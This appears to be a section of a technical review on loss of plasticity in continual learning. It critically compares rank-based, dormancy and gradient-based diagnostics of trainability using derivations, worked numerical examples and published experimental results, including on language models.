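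Wang and colleagues present their examples as isolating one cause of failure, in which the labels point in a direction that the output layer cannot use. These examples refute the claim that high rank is sufficient for learning, because a single counterexample is enough, even an artificial one. They do not show how often the failure occurs.

Evidence from trained networks is stronger for the claim that high rank does not guarantee learning than for the proposed mechanism. When Lewandowski and colleagues kept representation rank high with a penalty, the networks still lost plasticity. They conclude that low rank is a symptom of a deeper problem, but they did not test the mechanism, in which errors become orthogonal to the representations.

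*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) provides more direct evidence that training can move a network towards this kind of failure. When a network was fine-tuned on several tasks in turn, each task strengthened the output-layer directions it relied on, while directions with little support from the current task weakened. However, the effect on later learning was limited. Marreddy and Liu's findings may also not apply after a change of task, since they studied networks learning a single dataset. Their explanation fails for streams with random labels, where similar images need not have similar labels.

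### One checkpoint, two tasks

The regression checkpoint also supports a more general argument against label-blind diagnostics, which depend only on the checkpoint and the inputs. Suppose the labels 1 and −1 belong to the first two inputs instead of the last two, and all other labels are 0. The initial loss is unchanged, but inputs 1 and 2 each activate a neuron. After one step with learning rate η, the outputs are ηy/(4n), so a learning rate of 4n, or 400 for 100 inputs, fits every label exactly.

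The k-step gain is therefore 100% on the easy task and 0% on the impossible one, even though the weights and inputs are the same. No diagnostic that ignores the labels can predict both results. Exact Hessian rank depends on the labels, but here it differs only slightly between the tasks, at 98 for the impossible one and 100 for the easy one.

The same effect appears in less extreme form in ordinary data. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, trained wide networks on two classes of MNIST or CIFAR images with three sets of labels. The networks learned the true labels fastest, random labels more slowly, and labels that followed the kernel eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue very slowly. The initial kernel was the same in each case, so its rank could not have predicted this order. The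 sets differed in the share of the labels that lay in directions with large eigenvalues, which the fast-direction condition of Prakash and colleagues also measures.

High rank does not guarantee generalisation either. Chen, He and Su (2020), in *Label-Aware Neural Tangent Kernel*, consider photographs that each show a cat or a dog with a bench or a chair. A kernel should treat a dog on a chair and a dog on a bench as similar when the task is to tell cats from dogs, but as different when the task is to tell benches from chairs. The paper shows that for any label-blind kernel that works well on one labelling, there is a natural relabelling on which it performs arbitrarily badly. This result concerns only unseen data, since a kernel of full rank can eventually fit any labels on its training set.

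Diagnostics that ignore labels can still indicate how well a network learns on average across many possible tasks, which is how Lyle and colleagues define plasticity. If the errors have a fixed size and point in random directions, the expected reduction in loss from one small step is proportional to the trace of the kernel. Unlike rank, which counts the kernel's directions, the trace measures their total strength.

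The pattern found by Marreddy and Liu would also make a label-blind forecast possible. If the squared components of the error are proportional to the eigenvalues, the loss after k steps is proportional to

tr[(I − ηG)²ᵏG],

where G is the kernel. This formula contains no labels, but it doesn't favour high rank either. Suppose one kernel has ten eigenvalues of 1, another has one of 9.1 and nine of 0.1, and the learning rate is 0.1. Their traces are equal. After one step, 81% of the loss remains with the first kernel and only about 10% with the second, although the second has the lower effective rank. After 100 steps, the order is reversed, with almost nothing left for the first and about 1% for the second.

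*Local Redundancy* tests a label-blind measure of this kind on Continual ImageNet. The measure is the average squared length of the gradient on synthetic images whose labels are sampled from the network's own predictions. For classification, this average equals the trace of the loss-weighted kernel on those images. After controlling for task number, the measure's correlation with accuracy on the next ten tasks was 0.089, compared with 0.034 for the share of dormant neurons. Although the measure was the better predictor, it accounted for less than 1% of the remaining variation in accuracy.

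## Measures that use the new task's labels

A few labelled examples from the new task are enough to estimate the gradient of its loss. Wang and colleagues use this gradient to predict the k-step gain. Baveja and colleagues use the noise in the gradient and fluctuations in curvature to limit the size of training steps.

### Optimization readiness

Wang and colleagues' measure, optimization readiness, is the product of two quantities. The first is gradient strength,

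S = ‖g‖² / L,

where L is the loss on the new task and g its gradient over all the examples. The second, gradient reliability, compares g with the gradients ĝ of random mini-batches:

R = ‖g‖² / E‖ĝ‖².

The mini-batch gradients average to g, so the denominator equals ‖g‖² plus their variance. R is 1 if all batches give the same gradient, and close to 0 if their gradients mostly cancel. The table gives an invented example with batches of four.

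| Quantity | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1 | 0.5 |
| Squared norm of the mean gradient | 2 | 0.5 |
| Mean squared norm of batch gradients | 10 | 0.625 |
| Gradient strength | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient reliability | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Optimization readiness | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A has the stronger gradient, but its batches disagree so much that B has twice the optimization readiness.

Gradient strength is zero at both stuck checkpoints from the counterexamples, since the full gradient vanishes there. It also separates the two tasks that share the regression checkpoint. For 100 inputs, it is 0 on the impossible task and 0.005 on the easy one. One step can solve the easy task despite this small value because the curvature along the gradient is only 0.0025, which allows a very large learning rate. A low value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the curvature.

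### A lower bound on the one-step gain

The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth: when the parameters move, the gradient changes by at most a constant β times the distance. One mini-batch step then satisfies

L(θ − ηĝ) ≤ L(θ) − η g·ĝ + ½βη²‖ĝ‖².

The next line averages over batches. The mean of g·ĝ is ‖g‖², and by the definition of reliability the mean of ‖ĝ‖² is ‖g‖²/R, so

E[L(θ₁)] ≤ L(θ) − η‖g‖² + ½βη²‖g‖²/R.

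Moving L(θ) to the other side and dividing by it gives

gain ≥ ηS(1 − βη/(2R)).

The right-hand side is positive if η is below 2R/β. Wang and colleagues drop the factor ½ on the way, which makes their bound weaker but still correct. They require η < R/β, define α = βη/R, and arrive at

gain ≥ α(1 − α)/β × SR.

The learning rate that maximizes the bound depends on the checkpoint. With the factor of ½ kept, it is η = R/β, which guarantees a gain of SR/(2β).

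In *No More Pesky Learning Rates*, Schaul, Zhang and LeCun (2012) had already derived the same best step for a simple quadratic loss, which is the inverse of the curvature multiplied by the share of signal in signal plus noise. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) derived the largest expected improvement from one noisy step. If the curvature is β in every direction, their formula divided by the loss equals SR/(2β).

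### How much the bound explains

Optimization readiness ranks checkpoints by the gain each could make at its own best learning rate. But Wang and colleagues measured gains at a fixed rate of 0.001. If the curvature is 10 in every direction, the one-step gains of A and B are as follows.

| Learning rate | Gain of A | Gain of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.195% | 0.099% |
| 0.02 | 2.0% | 1.75% |
| 0.05 | −2.5% | 3.4% |
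| 0.08 | −16% | 4.0% |

At a learning rate of 0.001, A gains twice as much as B, although its optimization readiness is half as high. Smoothness also gives an upper bound on the gain of ηS(1 + βη/(2R)). For A at this learning rate, both the lower and upper bounds are within 2.5% of ηS. To first order, the one-step gain is therefore the learning rate times gradient strength, so a measure that contains gradient strength has a large advantage in ranking one-step gains. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, on photographs of clothing with rearranged pixels, gradient strength alone ranked the checkpoints almost as accurately as the product of strength and reliability.

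The theorem may not apply to the networks in the experiments. A ReLU network's gradient jumps where a neuron switches on or off, so β may not be finite. If it is, a reliability of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.001 satisfy Wang and colleagues' condition only if β is below 200. They acknowledge that their assumptions may fail in practice.

Predicting gains over 10 or 100 steps is a better test, because the gradient has time to change. For squared error in a linearised network, gradient strength is twice the average curvature of the directions that contain the loss, weighted by each direction's share of the loss. Suppose one checkpoint has 10% of its loss in a direction with curvature 100 and the rest in a direction with curvature 1, while another has all its loss in a direction with curvature 10. Their gradient strengths are 21.8 and 20. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.001, the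 first checkpoint's loss falls slightly more in one step, but after 100 steps it has fallen by 26% and the second's by 87%.

*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) describes a related problem in choosing learning rates. When gradients are noisy and curvature differs between directions, the rate that most reduces the loss in the next step soon becomes too small for steady progress in the flatter directions.

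Even 100 steps is short compared with a whole task. On Permuted MNIST, Wang and colleagues trained their networks with Adam for 10,000 steps per task, while the gains came from at most 100 steps of plain gradient descent.

### Training for a few steps instead

Anyone who can compute optimization readiness has labelled data from the new task, and could train a copy of the checkpoint on it with modest computation. Wang and colleagues estimated their measure from the gradient on 10,000 validation examples and from 128 batches of four. A 100-step trial with batches of four needs gradients for only 400 examples, plus two evaluations of the loss. A single trial is noisier than their average over 128 batches, but it directly measures how well the checkpoint trains and can use the intended optimiser.

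*Local Redundancy* includes a comparison of this kind, on predicting readings from electricity transformers. For each checkpoint, a new output layer was trained for one pass through labelled target data while the other layers stayed frozen. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss in this trial led to an average error of 0.1918 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.1937 for the label-blind gradient measure. Both the trial and optimization readiness require labels, so neither can help when the next task is still unknown.

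The better argument for optimization readiness is that it needs few examples. On Slowly-Changing Regression, Wang and colleagues estimated it from ten examples, and it ranked checkpoints more accurately than the four diagnostics did with 10,000. On Permuted MNIST, however, estimates from small samples sometimes did worse than representation rank computed on the full set.

Small samples also bias the squared norm of the average gradient upward, because some noise remains after averaging. For checkpoint A, ten examples would give 5.2 on average instead of 2. McCandlish and colleagues describe a correction that compares two batch sizes. If single examples give a mean squared norm of 34 and batches of ten give 5.2, the corrected value is (10 × 5.2 − 34)/9 = 2. Wang and colleagues' estimator omits this correction, which hardly matters with 10,000 examples but could matter with ten.

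Its two factors also help choose a remedy. Checkpoint A has a noise problem, so increasing the batch size from 4 to 64 raises its reliability from 0.2 to 0.8. At a learning rate of 0.05, the loss then falls by 6.9% instead of rising by 2.5%. B's gradients already agree, so the same change raises its gain only from 3.4% to 3.7%. A trial run would show a poor gain in either case, but not which of the two problems caused it.

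### Gradient noise and sharpness volatility

*A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability* starts from the same condition for progress, η < 2R/β. Baveja and colleagues then assume that noise dominates and leave ‖g‖² out of the denominator of R. The condition becomes η ≤ 2a/β, with

a = m‖g‖² / σ²,

where m is the batch size and σ² the variance of single-example gradients. The simplified limit is too generous when gradients are reliable. With a curvature of 10, it is 0.05 for checkpoint A, where the exact limit is 0.04, but 0.8 for checkpoint B, where the exact limit is 0.16.

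Their second signal is sharpness volatility. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which they estimate repeatedly during training and multiply by a factor that accounts for Adam's rescaling of the gradient. If μ is the running mean of this adjusted sharpness and s² its variance, the volatility is

V = s² / μ.

A step overshoots when the learning rate times the sharpness exceeds 2. Volatility matters because a learning rate that is safe at the average sharpness may be too large at the next step. One of their derivations uses Cantelli's inequality to show that the probability of overshooting is at most 10% if the learning rate is no more than 2/(μ + 3s), where μ is the mean sharpness and s is its standard deviation. For μ = 10, this limit is 0.2 if the sharpness is constant and 0.05 if s is also 10.

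For everyday control, they prefer a simpler limit proportional to 1/V, which they obtain by requiring the second-order term in an expansion of the error's shrinkage to stay small. But in the range where the expansion holds, that term makes the error shrink faster, so the 1/V limit is better understood as a rule of thumb. It has some support from their networks with an L2 penalty, where volatility rose before accuracy collapsed.

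Baveja and colleagues combine the two signals separately for each layer by adding a volatility term to the noise. The resulting threshold T satisfies

1/T = σ²/(m‖ĝ‖²) + V/m.

More noise or more volatility lowers the threshold. With the paper's batch size of 256, a volatility of 10 adds only 0.04 to the right-hand side, so volatility has to be large to matter much. The formula also uses the mini-batch gradient ĝ in place of the true gradient. Even if the true gradient is zero, m‖ĝ‖²/σ² averages 1, because noise makes ĝ nonzero. A threshold near 1 therefore doesn't prove that there is a useful signal.

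### A scheduler for the step size

The scheduler compares T with each layer's effective step size, the factor by which Adam multiplies the gradient, averaged over the layer's parameters. This factor grows when recent gradients are small. Every 40 steps, the scheduler lowers a layer's learning rate by 1% if the effective step size exceeds a safety limit set somewhat below T. Early in training, it also raises the rate by 1% if the effective step size is well below that limit. Over one task, these changes can reduce the learning rate by a factor of more than 100.

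Baveja and colleagues tested the scheduler on 40 random-label MNIST tasks, each with 250 passes through 21,000 images, and averaged the results over three runs. Each network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and used one of three existing remedies.

| Remedy | Without the scheduler | With the scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenated ReLU | Near chance throughout | Improved steadily |
| L2 penalty | Fell to chance | Kept improving |
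| Wasserstein penalty | Declined mildly | Higher and more stable |

The L2 penalty result is the clearest evidence that controlling the step size can prevent a loss of trainability. The network with concatenated ReLU failed from the start, so the scheduler mainly corrected an unsuitable learning rate. The comparison also lacks an ordinary schedule that lowers the learning rate during each task, although the scheduler's rates followed much the same pattern. A low constant learning rate isn't enough, since another of the paper's networks with an L2 penalty collapsed even when its learning rate was a tenth of the usual value.

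Removing either signal made the results worse with the L2 and Wasserstein penalties. With the Wasserstein penalty, using volatility alone eventually did worse than using no scheduler. With concatenated ReLU, using either signal alone caused a temporary loss of trainability but ended with higher accuracy than using both, so the benefit of combining them depends on the network.

Controlling each layer separately worked better than setting a single limit for the whole network. The first layer exceeded its threshold most often, and a global limit slowed the other layers unnecessarily. Baveja and colleagues suggest that the first layer is harmed most by changes in the inputs, but that cannot be the explanation on this stream, where only the labels change.

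### Why the gradient became weak or noisy

Gradient strength falls if the errors move into directions that the neural tangent kernel barely covers, and also if the whole kernel shrinks. Most measures of rank miss both changes. We can't tell from gradient strength alone which of them happened, or whether dead neurons caused it, but the active-neuron fraction may still help to find which layer has stopped responding.

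A weak gradient can also be harmless. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient of a nearly correct prediction shrinks in proportion to the loss, so S approaches zero as the network fits the task, even after division by the loss. Noise can also increase for harmless reasons. McCandlish and colleagues found that gradients usually became noisier relative to their mean as training progressed. When they cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16, the relative noise rose by the same factor, then returned to roughly its old level when they restored the settings. Two checkpoints may therefore differ in reliability because of their recent learning rates, even if neither network has lasting damage.

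High sharpness on its own does not seem to explain the decline either. In *Neural Network Plasticity and Loss Sharpness*, Koster and Kukla (2024) tested two training methods that favour flatter regions of the loss, using 100 Permuted MNIST tasks and 45 tasks of telling two digits apart. Neither method reliably reduced the loss of plasticity. At the higher learning rate, accuracy fell more than ten times as fast with one of them as with ordinary gradient descent. However, ordinary training lost little accuracy on these short streams, so the methods had little to prevent. The study also did not measure volatility.

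Some causes lie outside the gradient. Kastner and colleagues point out that Adam's running averages may still reflect earlier tasks and push the parameters in directions that do not suit the current task. Optimization readiness cannot detect this because it assumes plain gradient descent.

Whether to raise or lower the step size also depends on why the network lost plasticity. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) attributes the loss partly to growing weights, which make each step too small relative to the weights, and reports that the network regains much of its ability to learn new features when the learning rate is raised again. Baveja and colleagues mostly had to lower the learning rate for their networks with an L2 penalty, whose effective step size had drifted upwards.

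## Experiments that compare the diagnostics

The four diagnostics and optimization readiness require different data and very different amounts of computation. A scale-invariant measure does not change when all the activations, gradients or curvatures shrink by the same factor.

| Quantity | What it needs | Uses labels | Computation | Ignores scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rank | Activations of one layer | No | Forward pass, then singular values | Yes, except epsilon-rank |
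| Active-neuron fraction | Activations of all hidden layers | No | Forward pass | Yes |
| NTK rank | Gradient of each output on each input | No | One backward pass per output and input, then eigenvalues | Yes, except epsilon-rank |
| Hessian rank | Second derivatives of the loss, or a substitute | Yes, except in its Gauss-Newton form | Exact only for small networks | Yes, except epsilon-rank |
| Optimization readiness | Loss and its gradients | Yes | One full gradient and a sample of batch gradients | No |

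Three studies looked for networks whose ability to learn contradicts one of the diagnostics or a simpler indicator such as weight size. Wang and colleagues later measured how often each diagnostic puts two checkpoints in the right order.

### Correlations that change sign

In 2023, Lyle and colleagues trained 128 value-based agents on small decision problems made from MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. Each problem has ten states and ten actions, and the agent sees a random image from the current state's class. In one version, the agent earns a reward whenever its action matches the class number, so it has to learn to classify images. Another version assigns the images to states at random. In a third, only the correct action in the last state earns a reward. A correct action moves the agent to the next state, and a wrong one sends it to a random state.

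Each network's plasticity was measured every 5,000 steps by training a copy of it on ten random regression problems. The results were compared with the network's feature rank, number of dead neurons, weight norm and weight-matrix rank. Each quantity correlated positively with plasticity in some training problems and negatively in others. The sign depended on how the problem gave rewards for feature rank and dead neurons, and on the image dataset for weight norm and weight rank. For example, networks with larger weights lost more plasticity on CIFAR-10 but slightly less on MNIST.

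Lyle and colleagues conclude that none of the four is a robust cause, because a cause should correlate with plasticity in the same direction everywhere. This test is not conclusive, because a real cause can show the wrong sign if it varies together with something that has the opposite effect. The correlations were also weak, and in many problems there were none. If the 128 runs were spread evenly over the six combinations of problem and image set, each would contain about 21 runs, and correlations of 0.2 in either direction would often arise by chance. But weak correlations with unpredictable signs are a serious problem for a diagnostic, whether or not the quantity is a cause, because an engineer who measures a high feature rank in a new environment wouldn't know whether it is a good sign.

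The study did not correlate NTK rank or Hessian rank with plasticity, but a separate experiment examined curvature. Lyle and colleagues trained one copy of a network on changing targets and moved an identical copy in random directions, by the same distance at every step. They then computed the Hessian of each copy for a new random target. The largest eigenvalues grew in both copies, but much faster in the trained one, so distance from the initial weights doesn't fully explain the growth. In the trained copy, the gradients for different inputs also began to conflict. If a few eigenvalues grow and the rest stay the same, the energy rank and effective rank of the Hessian fall, so the result fits the later interest in Hessian rank.

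### Four activation functions on one stream

Lewandowski and colleagues kept the task stream fixed and changed only the activation function. They compared ReLU, leaky ReLU, tanh and the identity function on the same small MNIST set with shuffled labels that they used to test the rank penalty. All four networks reached a low error on the first few tasks. The error of the ReLU and leaky ReLU networks then rose above that of the identity network, which can compute only linear functions. The tanh and identity networks did not lose plasticity.

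Representation rank fell in the ReLU network, as its proponents would expect, but it also fell early in the tanh network, whose error stayed constant. Dormancy increased in the ReLU network but did not reveal the decline of the leaky ReLU network. Lewandowski and colleagues measured dormancy by the entropy of the activations, which is low if a few neurons account for most of the activity. This measure is related to the active-neuron fraction but has no threshold, so the two could disagree.

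The simpler indicators, update size and weight size, also failed to track plasticity loss. Parameter updates became smaller in the ReLU network and larger in the leaky ReLU network, although both lost plasticity. The ReLU network's weights stopped growing while its error continued to rise, and the identity network's weights kept growing without harm.

The tanh network's rank could not be used to predict when its plasticity would begin to decline, because the rank was constant by then. The earlier drop in rank could still be read as an early warning, since the same network lost plasticity in the longer run.

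Comparing activation functions is a hard test for rank as a diagnostic, because the function itself affects the rank. Gulcehre and colleagues found that switching from ReLU to tanh changed the rank considerably. The tanh result therefore refutes the claim that falling rank always accompanies a loss of plasticity. It does not show whether rank can identify the more trainable of two checkpoints of the same ReLU network, which an engineer would usually want to know.

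### High Hessian rank without learning

Lewandowski and colleagues concluded that Hessian rank, unlike the earlier explanations, was consistent with the loss of plasticity in all their experiments. *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability*, which Lewandowski co-authored, reports an exception. It compares two networks trained on random-label MNIST at a learning rate of 0.0001, one with an L2 penalty and the other with the Wasserstein penalty. Under L2, the Hessian rank stayed high while accuracy fell to about 0.1, no better than guessing among ten classes. The network with the Wasserstein penalty had a similar rank but kept an accuracy of about 0.65.

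This result qualifies the earlier claim, because the L2 network lost its trainability without losing directions of curvature. Prakash and colleagues' account can still hold where the spectrum collapses before learning fails, but a network can also fail without that collapse. The evidence comes from one pair of configurations with three runs each, and Baveja and colleagues estimated the rank from the empirical Fisher on only 100 examples. A network at chance has errors of similar size on most examples, which helps keep the empirical Fisher's rank high, so the exact Hessian might have shown more of a decline.

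The learning rate may also matter. In the paper's experiments with the step-size scheduler, which used a learning rate of 0.001 by default, networks with an L2 penalty had both lower Hessian rank and lower accuracy without the scheduler than with it. One would have to know which of these situations applies before relying on Hessian rank.

Baveja and colleagues suggest that the effect of a falling rank depends on the gradient's direction. When curvature becomes concentrated in fewer directions, the network may still make progress if the gradient also turns towards them. But if the share of the gradient's squared length in those directions falls from 80% to 20%, and the noise is equally strong in every direction, the largest safe step in them shrinks to a quarter of its previous size. Rank alone doesn't measure this alignment or the noise.

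Other indicators gave similarly contradictory results. Unit-sign entropy remained stable in a network with batch normalisation that lost its trainability, but fell in a leaky ReLU network that preserved trainability better. The gradient norm fell in both the network with batch normalisation and one with the Wasserstein penalty, and it fell faster in the Wasserstein network, which continued to learn. A gradient may be small simply because little loss remains.

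### Ranking thousands of pairs of checkpoints

Wang and colleagues wanted to measure how often the diagnostics are right, which counterexamples can't show. They trained ReLU networks on two streams of tasks, saved a checkpoint every five tasks, and tested the diagnostics on new tasks of the same kind.

| Setting | Slowly-Changing Regression | Permuted MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 2 with 5 neurons each | 3 with 100 neurons each |
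| Training tasks per run | 1,000 | 800 |
| Examples per training task | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Learning rate (Adam) | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Training runs | 20 | 20 |
| Checkpoints per run | 201 | 161 |
| New tasks for the test | 30 | 10 |

For each checkpoint and each new task, they computed the diagnostics on 10,000 examples. They then estimated the k-step gain with plain gradient descent, using batches of four examples and a learning rate of 0.001. A diagnostic's pairwise ranking accuracy is the share of checkpoint pairs that it puts in the same order as the gain. The 201 checkpoints of a single regression run form 20,100 pairs. Random ordering would score 0.5.

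The table gives the accuracies for gains over 1, 10 and 100 steps. All the energy ranks are squared ones.

| Diagnostic | Regression, 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | Permuted MNIST, 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.977 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.899 |
| NTK energy rank | 0.765 | 0.768 | 0.779 | not computed | not computed | not computed |
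| Hessian energy rank | 0.734 | 0.737 | 0.746 | 0.821 | 0.753 | 0.717 |
| Representation effective rank | 0.698 | 0.700 | 0.704 | 0.858 | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Representation energy rank | 0.689 | 0.690 | 0.694 | 0.828 | 0.834 | 0.844 |
| Active-neuron fraction | 0.671 | 0.673 | 0.679 | 0.346 | 0.377 | 0.391 |

Optimization readiness was the most accurate diagnostic in every column. Its lead was especially large in regression, where all of the older diagnostics did better than chance. On Permuted MNIST, effective rank was fairly close to readiness, while the active-neuron fraction scored well below 0.5.

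Readiness still failed clearly on some Permuted MNIST checkpoints, which had high values but gained almost nothing. Wang and colleagues do not investigate why, but one possible cause is high curvature, which the formula leaves out.

The Permuted MNIST checkpoints were also applied to Fashion-MNIST, a set of small photographs of clothing, without first being trained on it. Each of the ten new tasks had 1,000 images with rearranged pixels. The scores are for one-step gains.

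| Quantity | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 0.971 |
| Gradient strength | 0.969 |
| Squared gradient norm | 0.965 |
| Gradient reliability | 0.950 |
| Representation effective rank | 0.889 |
| Representation energy rank | 0.859 |
| Hessian energy rank | 0.852 |
| Active-neuron fraction | 0.534 |

The squared gradient norm alone was almost as accurate as readiness. Dividing by the loss and multiplying by reliability therefore added little in this test, and most of the advantage came from measuring the gradient on the new task. This is to be expected for one small step, because the gain is roughly proportional to the squared gradient norm. The change of dataset is also milder than it seems, because a new random arrangement of pixels makes the images unfamiliar whether they originally showed digits or clothes.

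### Ties, trends and short trials

Wang and colleagues' formula gives a diagnostic no credit for a pair of checkpoints with the same value. This penalises coarse measures, especially in the small regression network, whose last hidden layer has five neurons. The energy rank of its representations must therefore be a whole number from 0 to 5. Even if all six values were equally common, about a sixth of the pairs would tie, limiting the score to about 0.83. Energy rank scored 0.689, so it correctly ordered at least 82% of the pairs that didn't tie. Effective rank, which varies continuously and rarely ties, scored only 0.698 over all pairs.

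The active-neuron fraction has the same problem, because it can take only 11 values in a network with ten hidden neurons. A fairer score would count each tie as half correct, the average result of guessing by coin toss. That could change the order of the four older diagnostics in regression, but readiness would still score highest. Even if every error of the NTK rank were a tie, its score would rise from 0.765 to only about 0.88, compared with 0.987 for readiness.

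Ties also make the active-neuron fraction's low score on Permuted MNIST (0.346) hard to interpret. The score could mean that checkpoints with more active neurons usually learned less. But the fraction would also get this score if about 31% of the pairs tied and it ordered the rest at random. Wang and colleagues do not report the number of ties.

A more serious weakness is that all the checkpoints for a stream come from one training recipe, with the same architecture, optimiser and learning rate. After an early rise, the gain declined slowly, so the number of tasks seen so far would also order many pairs correctly. If the gain on Permuted MNIST peaked at the 21st of the 161 checkpoints and fell steadily afterwards, the rule "the earlier checkpoint learns better" would be right for every pair among the last 141 checkpoints, and so for at least 77% of all pairs. The Hessian rank scored 82% and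 effective rank 86%. Without the task number as a baseline, one can't tell how much these diagnostics add to knowing how long the network has trained.

The shared trend may also help explain why gradient reliability did so well on Fashion-MNIST. Reliability doesn't change if all gradients shrink by the same factor, while the squared norm does, yet both ranked at least 95% of the pairs correctly. They probably changed together during training. Checkpoints from runs with different learning rates or penalties would better show which one matters.

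*Local Redundancy* does correct for task number in its Continual ImageNet comparison, and the share of dormant neurons then hardly predicts later accuracy. Other common indicators were also weak, with correlations of 0.073 for the distance of the weights from their initial values, 0.046 for weight norm and 0.016 for the squared gradient norm on real training data. However, random differences in task difficulty would limit the correlation for even a perfect diagnostic. The paper's abstract criticises effective rank along with the other measures, but the published comparison does not include it. The gradient norm result is also not evidence against readiness, which uses the gradient on the task the network is about to learn.

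In the paper's transfer experiment on electricity transformers, choosing the checkpoint with the fewest dormant neurons gave an average error of 0.1960 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.1952 for choosing the one with the lowest validation loss. The standard errors were about 0.0005, so the difference is too small to establish that choosing by dormancy was worse, but it clearly offered no advantage.

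The short trials in Wang and colleagues' experiment also favour gradient measures over ranks. In a linearised network with squared error, 100 steps at this learning rate remove only about 10% of the error in a direction with a curvature of 1, while the 10,000 steps of a whole task would remove almost all of it. The number of such directions therefore has little effect on the gain measured in a short trial. The results on Permuted MNIST fit this explanation, since readiness's lead over effective rank shrank from 0.048 to 0.026 as the trials grew from 1 step to 100. The networks had also trained with Adam, so a trial with plain gradient descent does not measure how they would have continued to learn with Adam.

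The experiments do not test all four diagnostics equally. On Permuted MNIST, the "Hessian rank" is the energy rank of the empirical Fisher on 128 examples. Its accuracy fell from 0.821 to 0.717 as the trials became longer, whereas the accuracy of the exact Hessian rank in regression rose slightly, so the decline may come from using the Fisher in place of the Hessian. NTK rank was the most accurate of the older diagnostics in regression, but it has no result in classification. Wang and colleagues left it out on Permuted MNIST because the network has ten outputs, which makes its kernel hard to compare with that of a single-output network. They could have computed a joint kernel for all the outputs on a small batch.

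### Comparisons between training methods

Another way to avoid a shared time trend is to compare networks trained with different methods after the same number of tasks. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) did this for effective rank. On Continual ImageNet, the methods' order by effective rank matched their order by performance. When the networks learned a growing number of CIFAR-100 classes, effective rank did not order the methods. The curves crossed repeatedly, and six of the seven gaps between neighbouring methods were smaller than their standard errors. Prakash and colleagues found a similar problem with Hessian rank on a growing CIFAR-100 stream.

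*Load Balancing Neurons* also explains why weight size can mislead. When a dormant neuron receives no gradient, nothing counteracts weight decay, which steadily shrinks its weights. A network's average weight size may therefore fall because its neurons are dying, even though researchers usually treat large weights as the warning sign.

*PRIME* (2026) gives a reinforcement learning example in which rank and dormancy disagree. It trained agents to control drones that provide emergency communications. The share of dormant neurons rose to 40–45% with a standard method, compared with 10–18% with the proposed method, which periodically resets neurons. But the standard method had the higher effective rank, at about 9 to 10 compared with 7. The paper attributes this to noisy activations in dormant neurons. That is plausible because effective rank gives considerable weight to many small singular values,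 but the explanation would need to be tested by removing those neurons and recomputing the rank.

Low dormancy did not guarantee stable performance either. A simpler version of the method, which ignored gradients when choosing neurons to reset, had almost the same share of dormant neurons as the full method, but its performance dropped suddenly after about 2.5 million steps. As in the Atari studies, performance is only indirect evidence of trainability.

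### Language models

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also looked for warning signs in their multilingual language models. They measured how quickly each model learned Vietnamese by the area under its loss curve over 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), a much longer trial than in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The onset of plasticity loss is the point at which this area stops shrinking and begins to grow. They found that the number of tasks before onset was roughly

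1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83,

where P is the number of parameters outside the layer that represents tokens. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. If the formula holds beyond the sizes they tested, a model with a billion such parameters would begin to lose plasticity after about 1.8 trillion tokens.

The study measured only one of the four diagnostics, the share of dormant neurons, using a threshold of 0.01. This share rose in the models with 53 million and 106 million parameters, mostly because of a single layer in each. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the neurons in the eighth layer were dormant. But in a model with 12 million parameters, the share did not rise after the fifth cycle through the languages, even though the model continued to get worse at learning Vietnamese and lost more plasticity than the other two. The models use GELU,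 a smooth activation function, so a dormant neuron can still receive a gradient even though it contributes little to its layer.

The average size of the parameters was no more reliable. In the 53-million-parameter model, it increased over the first seven cycles while learning improved. In the 106-million-parameter model, learning began to deteriorate at the eighth cycle, but the average size fell steadily from then to the twentieth. The optimiser started afresh with every task, so its outdated running averages can't explain the loss of plasticity in these models.

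Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also examined the attention heads, the parts of a language model that combine information from earlier tokens, by computing the entropy of the weights each head gives to those tokens. They called a head "lazy" if its average entropy was above 90% of the maximum, meaning it weights almost all tokens equally, and "collapsed" if the entropy was below 10%, meaning it concentrates on very few. The share of collapsed heads rose in the 53-million-parameter model but fell in the 106-million-parameter one. Lazy heads became more common before the onset of plasticity loss in the 106-million-parameter model but only after it in the 12-million-parameter one, so they would have given early warning only in the larger of these two models.
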